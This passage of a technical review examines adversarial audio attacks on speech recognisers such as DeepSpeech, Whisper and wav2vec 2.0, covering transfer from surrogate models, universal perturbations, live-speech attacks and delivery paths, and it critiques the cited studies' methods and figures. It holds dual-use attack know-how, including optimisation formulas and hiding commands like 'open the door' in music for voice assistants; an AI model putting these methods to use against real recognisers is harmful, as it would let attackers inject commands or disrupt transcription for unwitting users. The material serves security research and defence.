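Comparing two attacks on DeepSpeech comes closest to measuring how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Carlini and Wagner used the weights and reached every target, even whole sentences. Taori and colleagues used the same 100 recordings but only the model's scores, and reached about a third of their two-word targets. They stopped after 3,000 generations, and most of the failures were only a few characters away from the target, so more queries would probably have narrowed the gap. Their search requires the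 scores, so an attacker who received only the transcript could not have run it.

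## Whether adversarial audio works on an unseen model

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute a perturbation on another recogniser, called the surrogate, and hope that the resulting adversarial example transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

A white-box result applies to a closed system only to the extent that the adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they also work on that system. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech produce every transcription they targeted. If their examples also worked on Alexa, anyone who downloaded DeepSpeech could build an attack on Alexa without querying it. The result would apply only to DeepSpeech if none of the examples transferred.

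Write f_s for the surrogate and f_t for the target, and suppose that the attacker computes δ from f_s. With t for the chosen text and y for the correct one, targeted transfer means

f_t(x + δ) = t

and untargeted transfer means

f_t(x + δ) ≠ y

Untargeted attacks transfer much more easily than targeted ones. Abdullah and colleagues mention a hypothesis from image research that every model gets a large volume of possible inputs wrong and that these volumes overlap between models. An untargeted example can fall anywhere in the overlap, but a targeted one has to fall in the far smaller region where both models output the same wrong sentence.

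Longer sentences widen the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer rates. If each word of a chosen text has an 80% chance of carrying over to the target model, independently of the others, a five-word command transfers intact with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. If an untargeted perturbation gives each word a 20% chance of being wrong, a five-word sentence contains at least one error with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real words are not independent, but the calculation shows why a transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted.

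### Choosing or building a surrogate

The simplest surrogate is a public model that the attacker expects to resemble the target. An attacker who can query the target can also train a surrogate by sending it recordings and using the returned transcripts as labels. Chen and colleagues note that attackers of image classifiers trained surrogates this way with hundreds of queries. Speech recognisers usually need much more training data, so a close copy is harder to make.

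A third option is to attack several surrogates f₁, …, f_K together and minimise

Σ ℓ(f_k(x + δ), t), summed over k = 1, …, K

in the expectation that a perturbation that fools several models will fool another. In 2021 Chen and colleagues knew of no audio attack that did this, although such attacks appeared soon afterwards.

All these approaches can fail through overfitting. Gradient descent finds whatever lowers the surrogate's loss, including quirks that no other model shares.

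### Targeted transfer between DeepSpeech models

Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech with the same data, architecture and settings. The models differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. To imitate an attacker who knows even the seed, they also trained with an identical seed. (They describe this second group as nine models in one place and as a single model in another.)

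The experiment used Carlini and Wagner's attack to try to turn each of 98 recordings, which all the models transcribed correctly, into each of 11 phrases, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". The resulting adversarial examples included quiet ones, which the surrogate transcribed as the target phrase with low confidence, and louder ones, which it transcribed as the target phrase with high confidence. None of the 17,243 examples made another model output the target phrase, nor did the phrase appear among the other models' ten most probable transcripts.

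To check whether the failure was specific to this attack, they repeated the test with PGD, keeping only examples with a confidence above 0.9. They report that none of these transferred either. Their total for this test, 239,968, omits 64,293 examples for "open the door" that the same table lists.

The 17,243 examples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The 98 recordings and 11 phrases allow at most 1,078 combinations, so many examples must be versions of the same attack on the same recording, which would tend to fail together. Still, no success in roughly a thousand combinations is strong evidence that the ordinary attack rarely transfers between these models.

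Abdullah and colleagues then made the task as easy as they could by replacing the 11 phrases with the transcripts that the model ranked second and third most likely. For "Mary had a little lamb", the second-ranked transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

| Target text | Transfer, low distortion | Transfer, high distortion | Target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 11 phrases | 0% | 0% | 0% |
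| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% | 63% |

Targeted transfer succeeded only when the target sentence was close to the original, and the louder examples transferred about six to ten times as often as the quiet ones.

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failures to randomness in training. A graphics card does not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors differ from run to run, and two training runs with the same seed end with different weights. This explains why the models were not identical, but not why the differences mattered so much. Image classifiers trained on similar hardware also come out different, yet adversarial images often transfer even between dissimilar designs. After the PGD test, the researchers themselves blame "some inherent property of ASRs", without saying which.

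### The reply by Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues suspected that the examples had overfitted to the surrogate. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on version 0.1.0 of DeepSpeech and added noise during the optimisation, a technique they took from earlier work on robust audio examples. In general form, such an attack minimises the average of

ℓ(f_s(x + δ + n), t)

over many random noises n. A perturbation that works only because of some fragile detail of the surrogate will fail under most of these noises, so the search moves away from it.

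Researchers hid ten everyday commands in a short clip of a song and tested the audio on two later versions of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's speech service, through both its programming interface (API) and its website. Five of the ten commands transferred to Microsoft's service. The table shows how many examples worked on the surrogate and how many of those also worked on other systems.

| Target phrase | Worked on surrogate | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Microsoft API | Microsoft website | SNR (dB) |
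|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 90 | 4.89 to 12.15 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 | 71 | 5.11 to 6.16 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 5.27 to 8.5 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 3.85 to 7.3 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 69 | 4.86 to 9.27 |

An example counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts or in the top five from Microsoft's API. A voice assistant normally acts on its top transcript, so an unknown share of these successes would not have triggered a command.

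The transfer rate also depends on the denominator. Chen and colleagues saved 150 versions of the audio for each phrase during optimisation. For "open the front door", 13 versions transferred to the Microsoft API, which is 22% of the 59 that worked on the surrogate but 9% of all 150. Since all the versions of a phrase come from one run on one clip, the safest figure is that five of the ten phrases transferred. For the other five, recognisers transcribed only fragments, such as "to my home" for "navigate to my home".

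For four of the five phrases in the table, more examples worked on Microsoft's API than on the next version of DeepSpeech. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robustness of the adversarial features may matter more for transfer than the similarity of the models. Another possible explanation is that the perturbations are loud enough to contain something close to a spoken command. At 4 dB, the song has only about two and a half times the power of the perturbation. A good commercial recogniser would then do better than an early DeepSpeech because it is better at picking speech out of music. Listeners might hear the command too, in which case the clips would not be adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues report no listening test for these clips.

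Their analysis of word timing is consistent with either interpretation. In one extreme case, DeepSpeech recognised "weather" from letters squeezed into about 120 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to say the word. Chen and colleagues expect such compressed words to transfer poorly because other models align text with sound differently. In their tests, examples with letter spacing closer to natural speech transferred better, so the examples that transferred best were probably also the most like speech.

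### What the two studies disagree about

The success rule cannot explain the different results on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues also searched the ten most probable transcripts in their main test and found no successes, so they would have reported zero under the rule that Chen and colleagues used for DeepSpeech. The rule matters more for the Microsoft results, where counting only the most probable transcript might have produced far fewer successes.

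Distortion probably explains part of the difference. Abdullah and colleagues give no signal-to-noise ratio, so nobody can match the two sets of examples for loudness, but their near-miss test shows that transfer depends strongly on distortion.

The original sounds also differed. Any unseen model will tend to transcribe the words in a speech recording unless the perturbation overrides them. A song contains no competing sentence, or at least one that the model transcribes with less certainty, which might make an attack on an unseen model easier. This did not help when the attacker had the model's weights, since Carlini and Wagner needed more distortion for music than for speech.

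The two studies partly agree about the models. Two of the five phrases never transferred to a later version of DeepSpeech, and two more transferred in only about one case in six. Only "where is my car" clearly differs from the pattern Abdullah and colleagues found.

The remaining dispute is over how far to generalise. Abdullah and colleagues wrote that gradient-based attacks could not currently achieve transfer between speech recognisers, and one well-documented success is enough to refute that. Chen and colleagues wrote that transfer is feasible "under similar settings", but they changed the attack, the original sounds and the target models all at once, so their claim is hard to accept. Neither study ran a direct test, which would involve running the noise-hardened attack on the 98 speech recordings at several levels of distortion, playing the results to listeners, and counting first-choice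 transcripts on the retrained models.

### Targeted attacks on commercial services

*Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) had already used surrogates to attack commercial services. It trained a small local model on the target service's responses. Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of *Devil's Whisper*, report that examples made on this model alone transferred poorly. The attack therefore combined the local model, which supplied information specific to the service, with a large open-source recogniser, which supplied general information about speech.

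In Devil's Whisper, Chen, Yuan and colleagues hid commands in music and tested them on services from Google, IBM and Microsoft and on devices such as Google Home and Amazon Echo. For 98% of the target commands on the devices, they could produce at least one example that worked. The chance that a given example works could be much lower, since an attacker who makes ten independent attempts at each command, each with a 32% chance of success, will also succeed at least once for 98% of commands. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists the attack's success rate on audio files as about 50%, with about 1,500 queries. Because it uses these queries, Devil's Whisper combines transfer with querying. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with only one attempt and no prior access to the service.

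The project's website, also called *Devil's Whisper*, warns that the hidden commands become easier to understand once a listener knows what they are. It recommends playing the samples to people who have not heard of the research.

In 2021 Chen and colleagues reused the code to make examples of "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house" that fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services. They used a Kaldi model as the surrogate. With DeepSpeech as the surrogate, they had failed to transfer the nearly identical "navigate to my home". The choice of surrogate may therefore determine whether a phrase transfers, although the two attacks also differed in method.

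Attacks also transfer more easily when the target is close to the original sentence. In *TransAudio*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023) delete, insert or replace individual words instead of imposing a whole new sentence. They argue that earlier attacks concentrated on the fixed commands of voice assistants and were of little use against general transcription. They also add a term to the optimisation that is meant to reduce overfitting to the surrogate, and they report success against open models and commercial services. This fits the near-miss test on DeepSpeech, where only targets close to the original sentence transferred. A small edit can still do harm, for instance by removing a "not".

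Some attacks use no queries. *Zero-query Adversarial Attack On Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a targeted attack that optimises the perturbation on several surrogates in turn, starting from a recording of the spoken command at reduced volume. This is a sensible way to find features that many recognisers share, since they all learned from human speech. It also makes the question about Chen and colleagues' clips more pressing, because if a trace of the command remains in the final sound, the unseen recogniser may be transcribing a quiet voice correctly. Only a listening test can show whether people miss that trace.

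### Newer models and targeted transfer

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) looked for the property of recognisers that earlier work had not identified. They found six factors that affect targeted transfer: input type, the use of cepstral features, recurrent networks, output type, vocabulary size and sequence length. Olivier and Raj say the analysis used a speech-command model. Such a model is much simpler than a full recogniser, which makes it easier to vary one factor at a time, but the analysis does not establish how large each effect is in a system that transcribes sentences.

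If the factors also apply to newer models, transfer should be easier when the model has no recurrent layers, as in transformers, or takes raw samples instead of cepstral features, as wav2vec 2.0 does. But Whisper chooses among more than 50,000 tokens, while DeepSpeech chooses among letters, and this larger output set should make transfer harder.

*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that targeted examples do transfer between recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, and calls such models "uniquely affected". The related paper *Watch What You Pretrain For* reached its targeted success rates at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. Relative to the original audio, perturbations at that level have less than a sixtieth of the power of even the quietest ones in Chen and colleagues' table, so a partly audible command is not a plausible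 explanation of these results. The success rates are calculated per word, so the share of complete sentences that matched was probably lower.

These findings limit the 2020 conclusion to the models it was based on. DeepSpeech is a recurrent model trained only on transcribed speech. A company whose product uses a self-supervised encoder cannot cite the DeepSpeech experiments as evidence that targeted attacks will not transfer to that product.

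### Untargeted transfer between open models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, measured how well untargeted attacks transferred among two small versions of Whisper and three sizes of Speech2Text (S2T), an encoder-decoder Transformer. The researchers computed perturbations on each model and tested them on all five, using 500 recordings from LibriSpeech and 500 from LJ Speech, another collection of read English.

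Their attacks all repeat the same step,

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g))

where α is the step size, clip enforces the limit on δ, and g is based on the gradient of the surrogate's loss on the correct text. (Gao and colleagues define the loss with a minus sign but keep the plus sign in the step, which would help the recogniser. The formula here follows what the attack is meant to do.) PGD uses the gradient as it is. A second attack adds momentum, a running memory of earlier gradients, and a third also smooths the gradient using nearby points. The attack that Gao and colleagues designed themselves, SAGO, sets the gradient to zero wherever a speech detector finds no speech. They expect a perturbation confined to the speech to transfer better, because models may vary in their sensitivity to speech and to other parts of a recording.

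The table shows word error rates on LibriSpeech under SAGO at 30 dB. Each row is a surrogate and each column is a target. Italics mark white-box results. Gao and colleagues recorded any rate above 100% as 100%.

| Surrogate | Whisper tiny | Whisper base | S2T small | S2T medium | S2T large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Whisper tiny | *100%* | 48.1% | 27.1% | 20.5% | 18.7% |
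| Whisper base | 51.2% | *83.9%* | 28.3% | 21.8% | 19.5% |
| S2T small | 24.9% | 19.5% | *100%* | 49.3% | 37.5% |
| S2T medium | 28.4% | 24.4% | 65.9% | *88.9%* | 51.0% |
| S2T large | 36.1% | 29.7% | 59.3% | 62.4% | *84.2%* |

Every perturbation transferred to some extent, while white noise at the same level barely changed the error rates. Error rates rose to 37–66% within a model family and to 19–36% between Whisper and S2T. Gao and colleagues illustrate the danger for video captions and car navigation with the 65% error rate that perturbations made on S2T medium caused on S2T small. That is the highest transfer result in the table, and it comes from two sizes of the same model. Someone attacking an unknown product should expect error rates closer to those between families.

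Perturbations from S2T large were also more effective against Whisper than those from S2T small, but the experiments included no Whisper model larger than base, so a larger surrogate may not help in general. With S2T small as the surrogate, SAGO raised Whisper base's error rate to 19.5% on LibriSpeech but only to 9.8% on LJ Speech. No method was best in every case. For example, the attack with momentum beat SAGO when perturbations were transferred between the two Whisper models.

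In *Time Shuffle* (2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting with a finding about how recognisers listen. They cut each phoneme into three pieces and shuffled the pieces, which made the speech unintelligible to people. The error rate of a wav2vec recogniser rose only from 2% to 20%, and that of a Conformer from 2% to 24%. They concluded that these models rely mainly on very short stretches of sound and can make do with several different sets of cues. Their attack therefore adds gradients from shuffled copies of the recording:

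g = ∇L(x + δ) + w · Σ ∇L(τ_m(x + δ)), summed over m = 1, …, M

where L is the loss on the correct text, τ_m is a random shuffle, and w is a weight. A perturbation that still works after shuffling cannot depend on one particular order of the pieces.

On 300 LibriSpeech recordings, the shuffled attack raised the error rate of the wav2vec surrogate to about 170%. On two unseen models, a Conformer and one with convolutional and recurrent layers, it reached 24.5% and 26.3%, compared with 12.4% and 15.8% for the basic attack. The shuffle thus improved transfer, but the error rates on unseen models remained far below the surrogate's. The attack could also change each sample more than eight times as much as Gao and colleagues allowed at 30 dB. Deng and colleagues report a 23% gain in transfer for speech recognition, but this is a relative increase. When they combined the shuffle with six existing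 attacks, the average error rate on unseen models rose from 17.3% to 21.3%.

The type of model also mattered in other recent work. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which perturbs a learned representation instead of the waveform, reports that most waveform attacks transfer poorly from Whisper small to CTC recognisers.

The evidence for commercial services is less complete. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) introduces AudioShield, which is meant to protect speakers from automatic transcription. It worked well on all four services tested, whereas each of three earlier methods did well on some and badly on others. However, the earlier methods' perturbations were trained towards the phrase "open the door". Someone who only wants privacy can accept any wrong transcript, so methods built for a chosen target may have been at a disadvantage. The older methods' uneven results also show why testing on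 a single service is not enough to call an attack transferable.

### From a public model to its private versions

The strongest transfer results come from attacks whose surrogate is the model the target was derived from. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a public recogniser on its own data and keeps the result secret. The attacker downloads the public version, computes an untargeted perturbation on it, and never queries the company's model.

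They tested two Whisper models, wav2vec 2.0 Large and MMS-1B, a multilingual recogniser, after fine-tuning on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. To keep the perturbation quiet, they limited every sample of it to

|δ(t)| ≤ √(P(x) / 10^2.7)

where P(x) is the mean power of the recording. If no sample exceeds this value, the power of the whole perturbation is at most P(x)/10^2.7, so the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 27 dB.

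The average word error rate of the private models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Nafez and colleagues describe this as close to what an attacker with the private weights could achieve, and report that the weakness persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. This is probably because fine-tuning starts from trained weights and preserves much of what the model has learned. The DeepSpeech models of 2020 had the same design and training data, but each was trained from scratch.

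The comparison is limited because Abdullah and colleagues required the model to output a chosen sentence, while Nafez and colleagues counted any transcription error as a success. A transcript with a 92.6% error rate is useless, but that rate does not show whether the attacker could have made the private model output a chosen sentence such as "open the door".

The attacker must also know which public model the company started from. If they guess wrong and use a model from a different family, the attack has to transfer between families, as in Gao and colleagues' tests between Whisper and S2T, where the target model still transcribed most words correctly.

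## What the attacker knows about the speech

Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and the segments that silence Whisper are both white-box attacks. But Carlini and Wagner had each complete recording before computing the perturbation, whereas a silencing segment works on speech that the attacker has never heard. The labels from white-box to no-box don't reflect this difference because they cover only knowledge of the recogniser. Chen and colleagues record part of it under a separate heading, "generality", which separates perturbations that work on any recording from those made for one. Their scheme does not cover an attacker who has heard the first second of a sentence and must act before the rest.

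*Hearing the Unspoken*, by Xie, Cullen and colleagues, fills this gap with an information operator H, a function that takes the recording x and returns only what the attacker can observe of it. A program g then computes the perturbation from that:

δ = g(H(x))

| Information | H(x) | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | x, the whole recording | offline optimisation |
| Partial | x up to a time t_p | live speech |
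| Hidden | nothing | universal perturbation |

A program that receives more information can always ignore the extra information. So on the same model and with the same limits on δ, the best possible attack with perfect information is at least as strong as the best one with partial information, which is at least as strong as the best one with none. A particular attack with more information can still be weaker than one with less if its search method is poor.

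Perfect information is a realistic assumption when the attacker supplies the audio. Someone who hides a command in a song chooses the song, and someone who uploads a video can alter its soundtrack beforehand, so an attack that takes an hour to compute is still practical. Such an attack would not work on live speech, because the speaker would finish long before it was ready.

### Universal perturbations

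An attacker who knows nothing about the upcoming speech needs a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on any utterance. All the perturbations in Lu and colleagues' comparison of decoders were universal. The attacker still needs some speech to work from, but it can be anyone's and can be collected in advance.

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a δ that ruins most of DeepSpeech's transcripts. They measured the damage with the character error rate (CER), here the number of character edits between the original output and the new one, divided by the length of the original output. The attack succeeds on a recording if

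CER(f(x), f(x + δ)) > 0.5 subject to |δ(t)| ≤ ε at every time t

A misspelt word is therefore not enough. They built the perturbation up from zero with DeepSpeech's weights and 5,000 recordings from Common Voice:

1. Add the current δ to the next recording xᵢ. If the CER already exceeds 0.5, move on to the following recording.
2. Otherwise, use gradient steps to find a small extra signal r that minimises c · ‖r‖² − ℓ(xᵢ + δ + r, f(xᵢ)), where ℓ is the CTC loss of the original transcript.
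3. Add r to δ and cut back any sample that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat the passes through the recordings until δ succeeds on a large enough share of a separate validation set.

A single pass may not be enough, because a signal that corrupts one transcript may not affect the next, and the cut in step 3 can undo earlier progress. The final perturbation is about nine seconds long. The attacker trims it for shorter recordings, and it does not cover the end of longer ones.

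The table gives the success rates on recordings not used to build the perturbation. Neekhara and colleagues also tried the same perturbations on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network. Loudness is measured on Carlini and Wagner's peak-based scale.

| Limit ε | Mean loudness | DeepSpeech | WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | not reported |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
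| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

An attacker who hasn't heard the speech can ruin roughly nine transcripts in ten with a perturbation about as loud as Carlini and Wagner needed to produce a chosen sentence, but can't control what replaces them. Neekhara and colleagues also write that 1,000 training recordings were enough for a success rate of 80.47%. Their table gives that same rate for 5,000 recordings at the same limit, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

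A chosen command is a much harder goal for a universal perturbation. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *CommanderUAP*, attempted it on a Kaldi model with full knowledge of its weights. They divided the task into two stages. The first perturbation makes Kaldi label whatever the person says as noise, and a second one, added on top, supplies the command. Both are optimised towards a sequence of frame labels, as in CommanderSong. Each update uses ten clips, and the clips furthest from the target get the most weight:

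wᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σ ℓⱼ, summed over the clips j in the group

where ℓᵢ is the loss on clip i and wᵢ the weight of its gradient.

Universal perturbations can overfit to the training recordings, just as ordinary ones overfit to a surrogate model. When Sun and colleagues used one fixed noise sequence as the target of the first stage, the perturbation worked on every training clip but on only 79% of the test clips. When they generated a new noise sequence for each pass, it worked on 98% of the training clips and 96% of the test clips, but training took more than twice as many iterations.

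The complete attack used 50 training clips and 100 test clips, each 2.5 seconds long. It produced the target command on an average of 64.6% of the test clips, with a range of 55% to 84% depending on the command. When the clips were replayed through a loudspeaker, the attack succeeded on 50.8% of them, counting a clip as a success if at least two of five recordings gave the command. Both sets of clips came from the same part of LibriSpeech, so they may share voices, which would make the test easier.

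These perturbations are about as powerful as the speech itself, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 0.03 dB. Sun and colleagues nevertheless claim "great imperceptibility". In their survey of 50 listeners, nobody could write down a word of the hidden command, but everyone noticed that something had been added, and 48% would not accept a conversation with such interference. Loudness also mattered in an earlier targeted attack on DeepSpeech by Zong and colleagues. Sun and colleagues report that its success rate was about 99% with no limit on loudness and 54% once Zong's team penalised loud peaks.

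An attacker may also know neither the speech nor the recogniser. In *AdvDDoS*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues made untargeted universal perturbations for commercial recognisers without querying them. They had to rely on transfer, and *DUAP* (2026) reports that they used several local surrogate models. *DUAP* itself also aims to disrupt a speaker-identification system with the same perturbation. According to *Whispering Under the Eaves*, which proposes a rival method, the AdvDDoS perturbations degrade the audio enough to be conspicuous. That is plausible, because an attacker who knows less has fewer ways to fit the perturbation to its target, and making it louder is the simplest way to compensate.

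### Attacking live speech

In a live conversation, the attacker has heard only part of the sentence before acting. This part is called the prefix, and it ends at time t_p. The attacker then needs a delay τ to record, compute and start playback. The perturbation covers an injection window of length Δ, from t_p + τ to t_p + τ + Δ. For example, with a prefix of one second, a delay of half a second and a window of three seconds, the attacker listens to the first second and disturbs the speech between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds. Speech after the first second cannot influence the perturbation.

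Xie and colleagues also assume that the attacker learns nothing more about the speech once playback starts, because the microphone then picks up the perturbation along with the speech. This assumption is cautious about the attacker's abilities, since the attacker knows exactly what the loudspeaker is playing and might be able to remove some of it from the recording.

Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, designed a live attack to keep a recogniser from transcribing a conversation. They rejected universal perturbations because an eavesdropper could subtract a fixed signal. They also considered it infeasible to predict the speech itself and attack the prediction, since a sentence can continue in too many ways. Their network instead predicts the perturbation directly. It takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of sound, to be played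 half a second later. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise the average of

ℓ(x + g_θ(earlier speech), y)

over many recordings, where ℓ is DeepSpeech's CTC loss and y the correct text. The network cannot know which words will follow, so it learns a sound that does harm across the likely continuations. One calculation takes 14 milliseconds, which leaves most of the delay for recording and playback.

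The researchers limited the perturbation to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude and compared it with two versions of PGD. The offline version had the complete recording, while the online version computed a perturbation for speech already heard and applied it to the speech that followed. The online version took more than three seconds, so it couldn't have kept up with a real conversation. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech.

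| Attack | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech behind a denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| White noise, same limit | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Online PGD | 20.5% | 27.7% |
| Voice camouflage | 80.2% | 47.0% |
| Offline PGD | 100.9% | 28.0% |

The order in the first column follows the amount of usable information. To test whether the network responds to its input speech, Chiquier and colleagues swapped perturbations between speakers. The error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. About a third of the increase in errors therefore remained when the perturbation was made for someone else's speech, and the rest depended on matching the perturbation to the speaker.

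For the second column, the researchers retrained their network against the denoiser and ran PGD for 30 steps instead of ten. However, the offline attack had access to the whole recording but its search failed to exploit this, and it did much worse than the live attack.

These tests added the perturbations to audio files. Chiquier and colleagues also played the attack through loudspeakers in two places while a person spoke, but they give only a few example transcripts and no error rates. The training formula also assumes that the network receives clean speech, but a microphone in the room would record the attack as well. The results show that two seconds of past speech help the attack against DeepSpeech, but not how well the system protects a real conversation.

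### Adding a forecast of the words

The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* keeps the live setting and gives the generator text as well as sound. The recogniser under attack first transcribes the prefix. Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, then continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens. A network with 7.3 million parameters combines the sound, the transcript and the forecast into a three-second perturbation. In symbols, the attacker observes

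H(x) = [x_p, T(x_p) ⊕ L(T(x_p))]

where x_p is the prefix, T its transcript, L the language model's continuation and ⊕ joins the two texts.

Everything in the brackets depends on x_p alone, so the attacker uses no future speech. The forecast also adds no information about the utterance beyond what x_p contains. It supplies general knowledge of English, which a small network would otherwise have to learn from its 100 hours of training speech.

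The attacker needs the recogniser's gradients to train the generator, and its transcript of the prefix each time the attack is used. Xie and colleagues did not play the generated perturbation through the air. They added it to LibriSpeech files and scaled it to a speech-to-perturbation ratio of exactly 20 dB, using the energy of speech that a live attacker would not yet have heard. They estimate that using the prefix's energy instead would change the ratio by 1.3 dB in the median case, so this matters little.

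The attack worked best with a one-second prefix and no delay, raising the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 Large from 2.05% to 35.63%, pooled over all test recordings. The table compares it with the other attacks in the study. The last three columns are averages over prefixes of one, two, three and four seconds.

| Attack | Information about the speech | Best case | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
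|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With forecast | prefix, its transcript, forecast | 35.6% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same generator, no text | prefix | 15.2% | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Voice camouflage, retrained | prefix | 12.2% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Universal perturbation | none | 17.4% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Real words instead of forecast | prefix, its transcript, words in the window | 23.5% | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
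| Offline PGD | whole recording | 17.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

A live attacker could not have achieved the best case. On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, the pipeline takes between 564 and 729 milliseconds, nearly all of it on the forecast. One second is the only tested delay long enough to cover this. Xie and colleagues describe the system as fast enough for live speech because it produces three seconds of sound in about 0.6 seconds, but the attacker still has to wait before the sound starts.

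The sound-only attack has no such wait, since its generator runs in a few milliseconds. It is therefore fairer to compare the forecast attack at a one-second delay, which averages 17.0%, with the sound-only attack at half a second, which averages 17.1%. This comparison is rough, because longer delays exclude shorter recordings and Xie and colleagues trained with a single random seed. But on the hardware they used, the extra delay appears to roughly cancel the benefit of the forecast. A faster language model could change that, since the forecast attack averages 19.2% at half a second.

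It is also uncertain whether the forecast itself helps. The sound-only version lacks both the forecast and the transcript of the prefix, and none of the baselines removes the forecast alone. When Xie and colleagues replaced Llama's forecast with the recogniser's transcript of the words actually spoken in the window, in effect a perfect prediction, the attack got weaker in nine of the 12 combinations of prefix and delay. This result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the quality of prediction is now the main constraint on live attacks.

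An attack can also be weaker when the attacker trains it on a different kind of speech from the target's. Xie and colleagues trained a second generator on Common Voice, whose speakers and microphones are far more varied than LibriSpeech's, and tested it on LibriSpeech. They report that the attack carries over between collections, and with a two-second prefix it largely did. The median increase in word error rate was 24 percentage points, compared with 29 for the generator trained on LibriSpeech. With a one-second prefix, where the attack is strongest, the increase was 18 points, compared with 33.

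The effect shrank further when the perturbations were tested on a different recogniser from the one they were made for. In the best case for the attacker, perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's error rate to 19.05%. Whisper small's error rate reached only 4.9%, about one point above normal.

### Why the offline baseline is not a ceiling

With no delay, the forecast attack beat offline PGD at every prefix length, although PGD had the complete recording, the correct transcript and the recogniser's gradients. Xie and colleagues call PGD a ceiling and conclude that the text makes up for the missing audio.

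PGD's 17.01% is not a ceiling if "ceiling" means the strongest attack possible with the whole recording. PGD had the same three-second window and 20 dB budget as the generator, so every perturbation the generator produced was also available to PGD. An ideal offline attacker could have used those perturbations and matched the generator's 35.63%. PGD scored lower because it did not find them.

The appendix describes a fairly light search. It mentions no restarts from other starting points, and PGD ran for 40 steps, each a fifth as long as the largest perturbation allowed. Five steps in one direction can reach that limit, so 40 were enough for the attack to use the full perturbation. But steps of that size are coarse, and a single run can settle on a poor solution. PGD also maximised the CTC loss, which can keep rising without causing more word errors.

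Other results in the same study suggest that PGD's weaker performance comes at least partly from its search. The sound-only generator, which has neither the future audio nor any text, beat PGD in eight of the 12 combinations of prefix and delay, so text cannot be the whole explanation. In three combinations, PGD lost even to the universal perturbation, which uses no information about the recording.

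Earlier experiments also suggest that wav2vec 2.0 is much easier to attack offline than 17% implies. Chiquier and colleagues' offline PGD raised its error rate to 94.5%, and Olivier and Raj's targeted attack never failed against it, even with quieter perturbations. Both attacks covered whole recordings, whereas a three-second window leaves many words untouched, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, they make it doubtful that 40 steps of PGD came near the limit of what an offline attack can do.

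A stronger baseline would start PGD from the generator's own perturbation as well as from several random ones, run it for many more steps, and keep whichever version causes the most word errors. This baseline could never score below the live attack, and the remaining gap would measure how much the live attack loses by not having heard the upcoming speech. The published comparison instead compares a generator trained on some 28,500 recordings with a short search that starts afresh on each recording.

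## How the sound reaches the recogniser

Xie and colleagues ran their attack only on audio files, which reach the recogniser exactly as the attacker wrote them. An attack on live speech needs a loudspeaker in the room. Loudspeakers, rooms, telephone lines and compression all alter the sound, and many perturbations that work in a file stop working after these changes.

### Delivery paths

Abdullah and colleagues distinguish four ways for the audio to get from the attacker to the recogniser:

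- Over-the-line: the attacker submits a file, such as a WAV file, which preserves every sample.
- Over-the-air: a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone records it. The equipment strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, the room adds echoes, and other sounds mix in.
- Over a telephone network: static, the phone codec's compression, lost packets and uneven delays all degrade the audio.
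- Other paths: the main example is lossy compression such as MP3, which discards part of the signal to save space.

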